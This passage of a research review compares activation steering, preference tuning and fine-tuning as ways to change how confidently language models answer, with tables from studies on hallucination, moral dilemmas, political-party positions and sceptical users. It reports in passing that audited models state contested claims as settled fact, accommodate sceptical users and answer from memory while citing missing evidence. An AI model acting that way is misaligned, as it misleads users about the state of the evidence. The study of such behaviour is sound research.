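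With steering, the share of confident false answers fell by a relative 29.6% on average across four models. The table shows averages over the three question sets. "Hedged false" is the share of all false answers minus the share of confident false answers after steering. It was effectively zero before steering.

| Model | Confident false | Hedged false, after | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
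| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% | 48.5% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 7.8% → 21.2% | 45.3% → 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 16.2% → 22.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 62.9% |

In Llama 8B and Mistral, only about a third of the reduction corresponds to false answers that gained a hedge. The rest corresponds to fewer false answers overall, as the models declined to answer more often. In the other two models, hedged answers made up more than half of the reduction. Ji and colleagues present the method as an alternative to abstention, but much of its effect was abstention, which fits how they chose the unsure group.

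In one of their examples, hedging turns into abstention as the steering gets stronger. They asked which river bounds Manhattan Island besides the Hudson and the East, and the unsteered model correctly named the Harlem River. At strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, the model first expressed uncertainty but still named the river. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name. On a contested question, steering at that strength would have removed the model's stance as well as its confidence.

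Another example shows that semantic uncertainty can be high even when the model knows the answer. Before steering, all four sampled answers that the paper prints named the right winner of the 2013 Grand National, a British horse race. They differed on details such as the jockey and the winning time, and the entropy was 1.83. After steering, the model declined to answer, saying it had no access to real-time data, which it didn't need to name the winner of a past race. Long answers to contested questions contain many more such details, so their entropy could be high even when every answer takes the same stance.

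Random vectors of matched strength, tested in Llama 8B, also reduced confident false answers:

| Question set | No steering | Random vector | Uncertainty vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

A random vector produced about three quarters of the reduction on TriviaQA and between 36% and 40% on the other two sets, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. The two vectors differ more clearly in the average VU of incorrect answers, which on NQ-Open rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with the uncertainty vector but only to 0.38 with a random one.

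### Features that turn "is" into "might"

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) changed a small set of features in Qwen3-4B instead of adding one vector. They found these features with transcoders, which are separate networks trained to imitate the feed-forward part of a layer using many units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders use the same idea to reconstruct the activations at a single point. Because each feature is inactive on most text, researchers can often work out what it responds to.

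The tests used 450 short stories. In a typical one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. The model should answer that it *is* if the story rules out both other boxes, and that it *might* be if the story rules out only one. These questions have clear answers, and the uncertainty comes from missing information.

Mazzaccara and colleagues looked for features that were more active in the uncertain stories and that pushed the next word towards "might" or "could" and away from "is" or "did". They then multiplied the activations of the top 20 by up to 3 on stories where the model had been overconfident. The same 20 features had very different effects on the three ways of expressing confidence:

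| Form of answer | Overconfident in uncertain stories | Errors that tripling the features corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Choosing "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The experiment's design partly explains the change in wording, since the researchers chose features that favoured "might" and "could" and the prompt made the verb the next word. The effect on "I don't know" is better evidence that the features represent uncertainty more generally. Steering changed the wording but barely moved the ratings, because in the overconfident cases the model was already giving the top rating an average probability of 0.95.

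Suppressing the features reduced the share of suitably uncertain answers from 99% to 0% on uncertain stories that the model had answered correctly. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty had no effect on the certain stories, and suppressing random features had little effect in either case. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model uses firm wording by default and that a few features override this when the evidence is incomplete. On this account, overconfidence occurs when the override is too weak.

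Multiplying a feature's activation has no effect when the feature is inactive. Boosting the uncertainty features this way could therefore be selective if they were active on contested questions and inactive on settled ones. But the researchers boosted them only on known errors, so these tests don't measure selectivity.

A further test used 70 questions about whether someone could do a probable thing and 70 about whether someone could do an improbable thing. This time, the researchers set the features to fixed values, between one and five times their activation in the stories, so the intervention had an effect even where the features would have been inactive. A judge model rated the answers from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain". On the probable questions, some answers moved from "Somewhat Certain" to "Somewhat Uncertain", and stronger settings had no further effect. On the improbable questions,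 stronger settings shifted the answers further, and some became "Very Uncertain".

Steering had a stronger effect on improbable items, which is a form of selectivity, but some of the changes were to the content of the answers rather than their confidence. When asked whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword, the unsteered model called it "certainly possible", while the steered model described "an unusual and impractical scenario". The second answer is about how sensible the idea is, not how sure the model is that it could be done. On a contested question, a similar change might weaken the model's stance instead of its confidence.

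### Signals that a probe can read but a vector can't use

Steering can fail even when the model's activations contain relevant information. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct wrong answers to medical multiple-choice questions, focusing on a pattern Liu calls overthinking, in which a model answers a question correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but gets it wrong in others after long reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. Another probe distinguished them from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

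Liu built vectors from the difference between correct and incorrect attempts and from the weights of the probes. He added them at one layer or several, alone or in combination, and also tried vectors taken from the end of the prompt. The 29 configurations used strengths from 0.5 to 3.0. At 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the residual stream at those layers. None of the configurations reliably improved accuracy in tests on up to 1,273 questions. Vectors specific to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). A vector for what the error types had in common lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

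The vectors changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions Liu examined in detail, but the changes didn't favour the right answer. A vector for refusal worked with the same code, so a programming error is unlikely. Each test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a gain of 2.5 points, so the evidence comes from all the configurations together, which aren't independent because they share vectors and questions. A small gain from one configuration remains possible, but a large gain is unlikely.

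Liu measured accuracy, which is harder to steer than wording because correcting a diagnosis requires changing the content of an answer, not only how it is presented. His results are therefore weak evidence against steering tone. He found that the information about correctness was more useful for deciding when the model should abstain. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, and keeping only the 60% of answers it scored highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. A developer could use such a probe to set the strength of a separate hedging vector, much as Miao and Ungar did for ratings.

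Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, studied evidence strength, a signal closer to what a model needs to hedge well. A claim backed by several large trials deserves firmer wording than one backed by a single small study. He collected 20,611 medical claims with evidence grades from "high" to "very low" and tested 22 open-weight models. A probe predicted the right grade for about 47% of claims in the median model. When the models stated the grade themselves, the median was 22%, slightly below the 25% expected by chance.

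This comparison may make the models look worse than they are. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automated database of clinical trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's estimated risk of bias ranked against the others. The models saw one sentence about a trial's results, which doesn't directly show this ranking. The probe was trained on more than 14,000 labelled claims, while the models were given eight examples at most. A classifier that used only the words and letter patterns in each claim had an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than the probes' median of 71.8%. The probes were probably detecting vocabulary that goes with certain grades, not an assessment of the evidence.

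Tayebi Arasteh then steered six of the models along the direction that predicted the grade, at the last token of the claim. The steering strength ranged from −1 to 1 times the average norm of the residual stream, far beyond the strengths used in Gemma. He measured the models' certainty from the probabilities of certainty-related tokens, not from full answers, and calculated how steeply certainty changed with steering strength. For comparison, he repeated the test with three random directions.

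The slope was higher for the grade direction than for the random ones in only three of the six models, and the average difference was −0.456 (p = 0.393 after correction for multiple tests). Steering changed some models' certainty, but no more than a random vector would have, and Tayebi Arasteh explicitly draws no causal conclusion. With six models, the test could have missed a moderate effect. He also obtained the direction by regression, and Im and Li found that a classifier's direction steered less well than a difference of means. The result therefore doesn't rule out steering certainty in medical answers, but it doesn't support doing so with a direction that predicts the strength of evidence.

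### From two options to open answers

Many steering studies score a model's choice between two given answers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used this format to test CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The behaviours included refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not expressed confidence. The score was the probability of the option that matched the behaviour, divided by the total probability of the two options.

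Like the DPO loss, this score depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can improve even when the vector makes both unlikely. Suppose a model gives the hedged and firm answers a probability of 45% each. If steering reduces these to 4% and 1%, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although 95% of the probability is now on other text. The vector has made the hedged answer more likely than the firm one, but it may not have changed what the model would write on its own.

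To avoid picking settings that just happened to work best on the test questions, Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them unchanged on another. The gains on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945. He also limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three standard tests. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still met the limit and improved the behaviour on new questions, compared with 72.7% with a limit of three points.

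Raj then tested sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in open-ended answers and found that the effects carried over unevenly, even when they had held up well on new two-option questions. One of the emotion vectors of Banayeeanzade and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, with a stronger effect in free text. A confidence vector that makes a model prefer "arguably" to "clearly" in a two-option question therefore still has to be tested on essays.

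### What predicts failure

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked why CAA works for some behaviours and not for others. He tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. One predictor of how well steering worked was the cosine similarity between each contrast pair's activation difference $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$, which is the average of these differences.

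When the differences all have a length of one, this agreement has a simple geometric meaning:

$$\lVert v\rVert=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(d_i,v)$$

The steering vector is nearly as long as a single difference when the average cosine is 0.9, but much shorter when it is 0.2, because most of the differences have cancelled out. Many researchers, including Ji and colleagues, rescale the vector before using it, which hides the cancellation unless they report the cosine separately.

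Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose pairs changed the activations in more similar directions. This correlation across datasets doesn't show that the similarity caused the reliability, because the behaviours also differ in other ways, such as how strongly the model already shows them. Researchers could test for causation by building vectors for the same behaviour from sets of pairs with more or less similar directions, then comparing how reliably those vectors steer. Pairs for hedging might have less similar directions if they mixed different kinds of hedge, because adding "arguably" to a sentence could easily change the activations in a different direction from adding a paragraph on the opposing view.

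Braun's second predictor was how well the vector separated the activations for the two kinds of answer. He projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' averages and measured how far apart the groups were, relative to their spread. Behaviours with less overlap were easier to steer. This too is a correlation, and good separation doesn't guarantee that steering will work. Liu's probe distinguished correct answers from overthinking errors fairly well, but steering with this signal raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

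Both correlations led Braun to suggest that steering fails when the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a single straight direction. For example, if hedging requires one shift for history and another for ethics, their average may suit neither. This is only an interpretation of the correlations. Liu provides some experimental evidence from a different setting. A small trained network that applied a different, non-linear correction to each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but this result (p = 0.025) would not be significant after correcting for the number of interventions he tried.

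Liu attributes the steering failure to overlap between the error direction and directions the model needs for the task. On average, 88% of each error vector lay along a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. This shows that removing the direction causes harm, but it doesn't establish that overlap is why steering failed, and Liu acknowledges that the direction might be necessary for correct reasoning. Steering did work with a refusal vector, which had almost no overlap with the error directions, but one success and one failure are too few to validate overlap as a predictor of whether steering works.

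Steering may also fail if it starts too late. Liu's probe could barely detect overthinking at the end of the prompt, with 54.4% accuracy against 50% for chance, so the signal developed while the model was reasoning. He also cites Zur and colleagues (2025), who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still contain uncertainty. In an essay, a vector first applied after the model has stated a firm verdict may be too late to change how the model argues for that verdict.

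The effect of changing the prompt depends on when it changes. Braun extracted steering vectors using seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly on average, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever type was used. Because Braun varied the prompts himself, this is experimental evidence that the form of the extraction prompt matters little, at least for this model. But Tan and colleagues (2024), whom Braun cites, found that vectors can generalize poorly when the prompt changes between extraction and use. Such a change can therefore cause steering to fail, though this finding doesn't explain how.

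Da Silva and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu, found that steering varied substantially across 36 models from 14 families. The families differ in architecture, training data and later fine-tuning, and any of these could explain the variation. A hedging vector that works in Llama therefore needs to be tested again in Qwen.

### Tests of whether a vector affects the writing

A steering claim needs evidence that the vector acts on the generation pathway, the internal computation that determines which tokens the model writes. The basic control is a random vector of the same length. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3.1 8B, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction, so it may disturb the output less than a learned vector of equal length. Raj therefore also used vectors that changed the model's output outside the target behaviour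 as much as the learned one did. Raj built a third set of control vectors from the same examples with shuffled labels, which preserves the topics and formats but removes the contrast. CAA substantially outperformed all three kinds of control.

If steering one way makes answers gradually firmer and steering the other way makes them gradually less firm, the effect is harder to explain by general damage to the model. A damaged model might become vaguer or decline to answer, but it is less likely to become firmer when the steering is reversed. The vector of Ji and colleagues passes this test, as do the features of Mazzaccara and colleagues, since boosting and suppressing them had opposite effects. The test requires a model whose answers can become both firmer and less firm, and one that already answers without hedging can't become much firmer.

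The questions should also be new, ideally on new subjects. On NQ-Open, the uncertainty vector from TriviaQA reduced confident false answers to 26.2%, the same rate as the vector built from all three question sets. But those sets all contain short factual questions, and a signal can disappear quickly under a larger change. The average AUROC of Tayebi Arasteh's probes fell from about 72% to 52%, close to chance, when the claims came from a grading system that was not in the training data. A hedging vector built from disputes in ancient history would need to be tested on a subject such as economics or ethics.

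Researchers have to score whole answers, and to score stance, hedging and abstention separately. The VU scale combines them, because it treats declining to answer as the highest degree of uncertainty. It would give "I am unable to verify the cause" a higher score than "Drought was probably the main cause".

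## Experiments on contested moral, political and scientific questions

Most experiments so far have used questions with known correct answers. Fewer have used moral, political and scientific disputes, and many of these still test facts, such as what position a party takes or which of two documents is right. Fine-tuning or steering a model can change its stance on a disputed question, the confidence it expresses, or both, and few studies measure the two separately.

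### Contested claims without a hedge

An audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* looked for subjects on which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, states contested claims as settled fact. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acted as the auditor. Its instructions gave the effect of seed oils on inflammation and the cause of the Bronze Age collapse as examples of contested subjects. In each round, the auditor named a kind of contested claim, wrote 20 questions about it and put them to GPT-4o mini. A program then counted the answers that contained no word from a list of hedges. The aim was to find kinds of claim on which more than 33% of answers had no hedge, and the budget of 600 questions allowed 30 rounds.

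With that many tests, some patterns will appear by chance. The paper's search method, DISCO, combines the evidence for each pattern over as many as three rounds and sets a higher standard of proof when it has tested more patterns. The aim is that, on average, no more than 10% of the reported patterns are false. A fresh copy of the auditor then tried to reproduce each one with 100 new questions. At that size, about 42 unhedged answers are enough to show a rate above 33%. The table compares DISCO with three simpler searches:

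| Search method | Patterns reported per run | Patterns reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 12.0 | 11.7 |
| Auditor keeps a log of all answers and judges for itself | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| Auditor asks GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Auditor spreads its questions over fixed categories | 1.9 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o mini therefore answers some kinds of contested question without hedging. The fixed categories showed no reliable pattern, which suggests that these answers cluster in narrower subjects. The model's descriptions of its own habits barely helped to find them.

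The audit searched for the subjects GPT-4o mini handled worst, and the patterns it found may overlap, so the figure of twelve patterns per run doesn't measure how often a typical user gets an unhedged answer. The auditor also decided which claims were contested, so if it picked one that specialists regard as settled, a firm and correct answer counted as overconfidence. All the questions were meant to be about contested claims, so the audit can't show whether the model hedges more on contested claims than on settled ones.

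### Political questions with clear and unclear evidence

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, scored models' confidence on political subjects without deciding who is right. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where a party stood on a policy in the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. The policies are contested, but how sure a model should be about the party's position depends only on the evidence it is given. Each prompt included a passage based on the party's own explanation, taken from a website that helps voters compare parties. The researchers then removed or altered the passage.

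Three smaller models judged each answer by a list of yes-or-no questions. The questions covered whether the answer represented the evidence accurately, whether it avoided taking sides, and whether its certainty fitted the evidence. An answer could lose points for sounding sure when the evidence was vague, and also for sounding doubtful when the evidence was clear. Averaged over the three models, the German results were:

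| Evidence in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear statement of the party's position | 97% |
| Same statement among irrelevant passages | 96–98% |
| Statement swapped for a distant party's position | 96–98% |
| No statement | 86% |
| Vague statement | 85% |
| Two statements that contradict each other | 80% |

When there was no statement, GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen nearly always pointed out that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. Those answers matched the party's real position in 93% of cases for Claude and 79% for Qwen. Peters and colleagues count them as failures, because parties change their positions after a model's training ends. That standard is strict, since a reader who learns that the source is missing and then gets a correct answer, clearly labelled as memory, is arguably better off than one who gets a refusal.

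When the evidence was vague, only 61% of answers made that clear to the reader. About a quarter added claims that the evidence didn't support and presented them as the party's view.

When given contradictory statements, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first, while Claude mentioned both without fully covering either. The first statement was usually the party's real position, so the preference for it may have come from what the models had memorized rather than from the order. This preference did not appear in the Dutch data. In the German data, errors of content and errors of certainty were strongly correlated (0.87). This makes sense, because a model can't explain that two statements conflict without reporting both. Adding "probably" to a one-sided answer would fix neither error, so a method that only changes tone would probably do little here.

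The models also toned down the parties' language, GPT-5.4 most of all. The effect was largest for the AfD, a German far-right party, and it shrank when the researchers replaced the party's name with a neutral label. The exact rates are uncertain because the judges agreed less on toning down than on other signs of bias, and because the researchers' editing had made some of the original passages more intense. Still, the finding suggests that any method that makes a model sound less sure could lead it to misreport firm positions, for example by changing "the party will abolish the tax" to "the party may favour abolishing the tax".

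The study used one answer per question and no human judges. Neither the work by Peters and colleagues nor the GPT-4o mini audit involved trying to change the models.

### A sceptical user and settled science

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* varies the user's attitude instead of the evidence. The user is neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution, which specialists regard as settled although many people don't. The concern is that a model might accommodate a sceptical user by retreating from the consensus to a false balance, in which an established finding and its rejection appear equally credible. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B gave 135,000 answers in total.

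On single questions about climate change, Llama used more consensus-asserting language when the user was strongly sceptical, but no more hedging or two-sided language. A concerned user had almost no effect, so Llama was reacting specifically to doubt, not to any expressed attitude. A judge model compared pairs of answers and found the one to the strong sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of them. Llama backed the consensus in both conditions and only asserted it more firmly to the sceptic, so the change was in expressed confidence, although the paper calls it a change of stance.

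The result did not hold for every topic and model. On the measure of assertive language, Llama's rebuttals of climate myths rose by 0.133 under strong scepticism, while its rebuttals of vaccine myths fell by 0.050. Qwen's answers about vaccines showed no such reversal. In longer conversations, where the user grew more sceptical over five turns and ended with conspiracy theories, Llama's average assertiveness score fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54, because plain statements of fact lost 0.38 points while rebuttals of myths gained 0.50. Each condition had few questions, so the sizes of these changes are rough estimates, but a single-turn test would have missed the pattern.

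To explain why the models differed, the study trained linear probes to tell neutral prompts from strongly sceptical ones. The best probes were 100% accurate in Llama and Qwen but only 72% accurate in Mistral, whose single-turn answers barely changed. The paper concludes that Mistral seems robust only because it largely fails to represent the user's doubt.

The evidence for this is weak. The reported confidence intervals match a test on only 50 examples per model, which is very few for activations with thousands of dimensions. A non-linear probe scored 46% in Mistral, below the 50% expected by chance, which could result from too little data as easily as from a missing signal. Mistral also became more assertive over the five-turn conversations, so scepticism must affect its processing at some point. Even a probe with perfect accuracy may have learned only to detect the different words in sceptical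 prompts.

In its one causal test, the study copied Llama's hidden state at one layer from the neutral prompt into the run with the sceptical prompt. If the user's doubt affected Llama's answers through that layer, Llama should have answered as it did for a neutral user. It did so on half of the questions, and on 83% of those where the two prompts had led to different behaviour, but the effect was far from statistically significant (p = 0.39). The positive control, meant to show that the procedure could change an answer, had no effect at moderate strength and only a small one at full strength. The paper therefore makes no firm causal claim, and it is still unclear whether changing this layer would make Llama more or less assertive.

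### Steering a model to disclose a conflict

A model that gives one side of a dispute may have processed the other side without mentioning it. Assefa and Cho (2026) studied this in *Hidden Commitment*, using a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question and two documents with incompatible answers. For example, one document said the first Pokémon game came out in 1996, and the other said 1989. The questions were factual, but the setup resembles a contested question where a model has read two opposing accounts.

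Even when the prompt asked the model to point out any conflict between the documents, it did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 cases. In most of these (22.4% of all cases), it also declined to choose between them. In the other 12.9%, it still favoured one document.

Assefa and Cho first looked for a direction in the model's activations that tracked which document an answer came from. They took the mean difference between activations for answers from the second document and answers from the first, at layer 13, around the model's answer tokens. On new questions, this direction separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC of 0.99. It still worked when they swapped the order of the documents, so it wasn't just tracking which document was true or which came first in the original dataset.

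Adding or subtracting the learned direction changed which document the model used. Without steering, 51.5% of answers came from the second document. At a strength of 3, adding the direction raised the share to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. Random directions, matched for size and orthogonal to the learned one, left the share between 51.0% and 52.3%. Nearly all of the changed answers moved the intended way (41 of 42 with the direction added and 35 of 36 with it subtracted). This is good evidence that steering changed the model's stance, but steering did not leave the reader better informed about the conflict.

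Disclosure depended on a different direction, which was clearest at layer 17, before the model had written anything. It separated answers that mentioned the conflict from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.77, or 0.86 if the model also had to decline to choose. The researchers tested it on cases where the model had given a one-sided answer even though the prompt asked for disclosure. They added it as a vector at the last prompt token and the first 12 tokens of the answer. The most effective version also used a second vector, at layer 23, that pushed the model away from settling on one side.

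The combined vectors made the model disclose the conflict in 58 of 141 cases (41%). To exclude questions that the model could answer from memory, Assefa and Cho also looked at the 109 cases where it couldn't answer without the documents. The results there were:

| Steering | Disclosed the conflict, out of 109 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Layer 17, strength 6 | 20 |
| Layer 17, strength 8 | 29 |
| Layer 17, strength 10, and layer 23, strength 12 | 46 |

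Steering changed the model's expressed confidence in all 46 cases. In 27 of them it also removed the model's stance, and in the other 19 the model described the conflict but leaned towards one document. The loss of stance is partly by design, since the second vector came from comparing undecided answers with decided ones. A developer who wanted the model to say "historians disagree, but drought is the better explanation" would need to build the vectors from answers like those 19.

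The evidence that the vectors have a specific effect is weaker for disclosure than for source choice. The starting rate is zero because the test included only failures, and almost any disturbance might turn a few of them into successes. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, random vectors produced a sizeable share of the apparent benefit. Assefa and Cho also built matched random directions for disclosure, but their text gives control rates only for source choice. The disclosure vectors also needed two to four times the strength, which makes a general disturbance more likely.

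The disclosure vectors were not tested on prompts whose documents agreed, so it is unknown whether they would make the model report conflicts that don't exist. In the Pokémon example, the steered model gave both dates and said that the documents could not settle which was right. This is a fair account of the documents, but the first game did come out in 1996, so the reader gets a true date and a false one with no indication of which is correct.

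A smaller check in Gemma 3 1B gives only weak support to the finding on source choice. Steering with the learned vector switched the source in 28 of 960 runs, compared with 2 of 960 for a random direction. It changed the wording in 83 runs, so most of the changes it caused did not involve the choice of document. Gemma also had a separate signal for disclosure, again at layer 17, but the researchers report no successful attempt to steer with it.

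### Moral dilemmas

There may be no fact that could later settle a moral question. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas, each a choice between keeping a moral rule and breaking it. In one, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that holds them. The researchers then changed one detail at a time by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing the strangers with the decision-maker's family.

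Each model answered every version 60 times, across three question formats and both orders of the options. The share of answers that break the rule therefore measures internal confidence through repeated sampling and doesn't depend on a single wording. In the plain versions, the median share was below 50% for 19 of the 22 models. Nearly all the models broke the rule more often once the researchers added a detail, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that rarely broke the rule to begin with shifted by about as much as the others.

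An average shift of 10 points may mean that the model makes the same choice slightly less often in every dilemma, or that it has reversed its choice in one dilemma out of ten. Only a reversal is a change of stance, so Sauter and Schirmer also define a flip rate, the share of dilemmas in which the more frequent choice changes. Neither measure covers expressed confidence, because the scoring reduces each answer to one of two actions. "I would kill him" and "with great reluctance, I think I would kill him" count the same.

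Sauter and Schirmer then extracted a direction for this sensitivity from the models' activations. They report that adding it while the model runs can reliably raise or lower how much the extra details affect the model's answers. They suggest that a legal system might need low sensitivity to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need more.

This is steering of stance, or more exactly of how stance depends on the situation. The size of the shift alone isn't enough to interpret a result. Suppose a model breaks the rule in 20% of answers to the plain dilemma and 30% when its family is involved. A vector that makes both figures 20% has removed the influence of the family. A vector that makes them 95% and 96% also nearly eliminates the shift, but only by making the model break the rule almost every time. A smaller shift can count as lower sensitivity only if the choices in the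 plain version stay roughly constant.

The added details change more than the wording of a dilemma, so a model that is less sensitive to them is not necessarily more consistent. Many people think it matters morally who is in danger. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties raised the share who would break the rule by 12.2 percentage points, vivid suffering by 10.5 and explicit consequences by 8.3. Most of the models, by contrast, reacted most strongly to consequences.

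The survey also suggests that a model fitted to the spread of human opinion on one version of a dilemma might not match it on another. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the plain dilemmas, and OpenHermes 2.5, an older open model based on Mistral 7B, agreed on only 35%. Yet when the researchers described the victims' suffering, OpenHermes's shifts correlated better with people's (0.61, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o mini). These correlations are imprecise because they are based on 20 dilemmas at most.

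### How much a model should hedge

Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse. On one view, an unhedged answer to a disputed question misleads the reader about the state of the evidence. Assefa and Cho argue that people who use a model for medical, legal or civic questions may need to know that an answer comes from one contested source. On the same reasoning, the audit of GPT-4o mini counts an unhedged answer to a contested question as a sign of overconfidence.

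The opposing concern is that hedging can also mislead. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* cites research on science communication, including a 2004 study by Boykoff and Boykoff of climate coverage in leading American newspapers, to argue that presenting two sides of a settled question makes the public less aware that a consensus exists. Hedging can also be evasive, since a model that calls every question complicated will seldom be caught in an error but will give little help to someone who has to make a decision.

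Peters and colleagues consider it a failure when a model's answer obscures the limits of the evidence or expresses unfounded doubt, because both harm a citizen's ability to form and revise beliefs independently. In their view, a warning that the evidence is flawed prompts the reader to treat the answer with caution.

The arguments for and against hedging are partly about different questions. The case for it concerns disputed claims and the case against it concerns settled ones, so a model that hedged only on disputed claims could satisfy both sides. But someone still has to decide which claims are disputed. Peters and colleagues could do so because they wrote the evidence themselves, and the study of sceptical users covered three subjects with a well-documented consensus. The GPT-4o mini audit used a language model to decide. Many real questions are partly settled and partly disputed. For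 instance, specialists might agree that seed oils don't cause inflammation at normal intakes but disagree about very high intakes, so a single label for the whole question would be wrong for part of it.

There is also a disagreement about what a good hedge is, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the list of disputed questions. Consider three answers about the Bronze Age collapse, from a model that has read one historian who blames drought and another who blames invaders:

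1. "Drought caused it."
2. "Drought may have caused it."
3. "Historians are divided. One camp blames drought and the other blames invaders."

Only the second answer passes a test that counts hedge words, unless the word list includes a phrase such as "are divided". Peters and colleagues' standard would favour the third answer, because the second never mentions that the sources conflict. The third is also the most useful to a reader who wants to look further, but it takes no side, so it would not suit a developer who wants the model to keep its stance.

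A developer needs different example pairs for preference tuning or steering depending on whether the model should describe both camps on a contested question or only add words such as "may". Describing both camps is the harder task because it requires information about what each camp believes. If the pairs that teach it don't also cover settled questions, the model may also learn to invent a second camp where none exists.

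## Direct comparisons of fine-tuning and steering, with their side effects

No published study seems to use both DPO and activation steering to change the same model's confidence on contested questions. The closest experiments compare fine-tuning, steering or prompting on moral values, emotions, personality traits and logical reasoning. They provide only indirect evidence about confidence, since a method that is good at making a model sound angry may be poor at making it hedge.

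### Moral verdicts

Of these subjects, everyday moral disputes are the closest to contested questions. Nie, Mai and colleagues (*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, 2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B give less weight to one value at a time, such as security, achievement or conformity. They compared SFT, DPO and CAA, all starting from the same 594 first-person statements, each expressing one of ten values.

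For SFT, the researchers turned the statements into survey questions with ratings from 1 to 6. In the training answers, they rated every statement about the target value 1 and kept the model's own ratings for the rest. For DPO, a language model wrote an opposing version of each statement. Training then favoured the opposing versions for the target value and the originals for all other values. The CAA vector was the mean difference in activations between the opposing versions and the originals, and the researchers added it either to the residual stream or to a layer's attention output.

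The test used Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just paid off some debts and refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that people strongly or weakly committed to that value would give. Two human annotators checked a sample of these labels and found most of them reasonable.

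The researchers measured the probability of three verdicts: in the wrong, not in the wrong, and neutral. The score is the rise in probability of the weak-commitment verdict, minus the rise for the strong-commitment verdict, plus half the rise for the remaining one. Moving 10 percentage points straight from the strong-commitment verdict to the weak-commitment one therefore scores 20. The averages over 2,838 posts were:

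| Model | SFT | DPO | CAA, residual stream | CAA, attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

SFT clearly did best. DPO and steering averaged near zero, but they often changed the verdicts substantially in the wrong direction. In Llama, the residual-stream vectors scored +7.3 for self-direction, −5.1 for security and −15.8 for achievement. In Qwen, DPO scored +8.3 for universalism and −8.3 for achievement. Nie and colleagues chose the steering layer by its effect on survey answers and don't report a search over strengths. A larger multiplier alone probably wouldn't help a vector that pushes the verdict the wrong way.

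SFT's largest average also depends heavily on one value. Qwen scored 60.7 for security, and its average over the other six values was 9.5.

The wording of the training statements mattered about as much as the method. SFT moved verdicts on posts about conformity in the wrong direction in all three models. Many of the conformity statements were about obeying rules or holding back. When the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them as things the speaker actively does, the scores rose from below zero to between 2.0 and 3.6. They also had the universalism statements rewritten to be less active, and SFT's universalism score in Qwen fell from 14.6 to −11.8, below the 8.3 that DPO had reached with the original statements. The same rewriting might have lowered DPO's score too, but they didn't test this.

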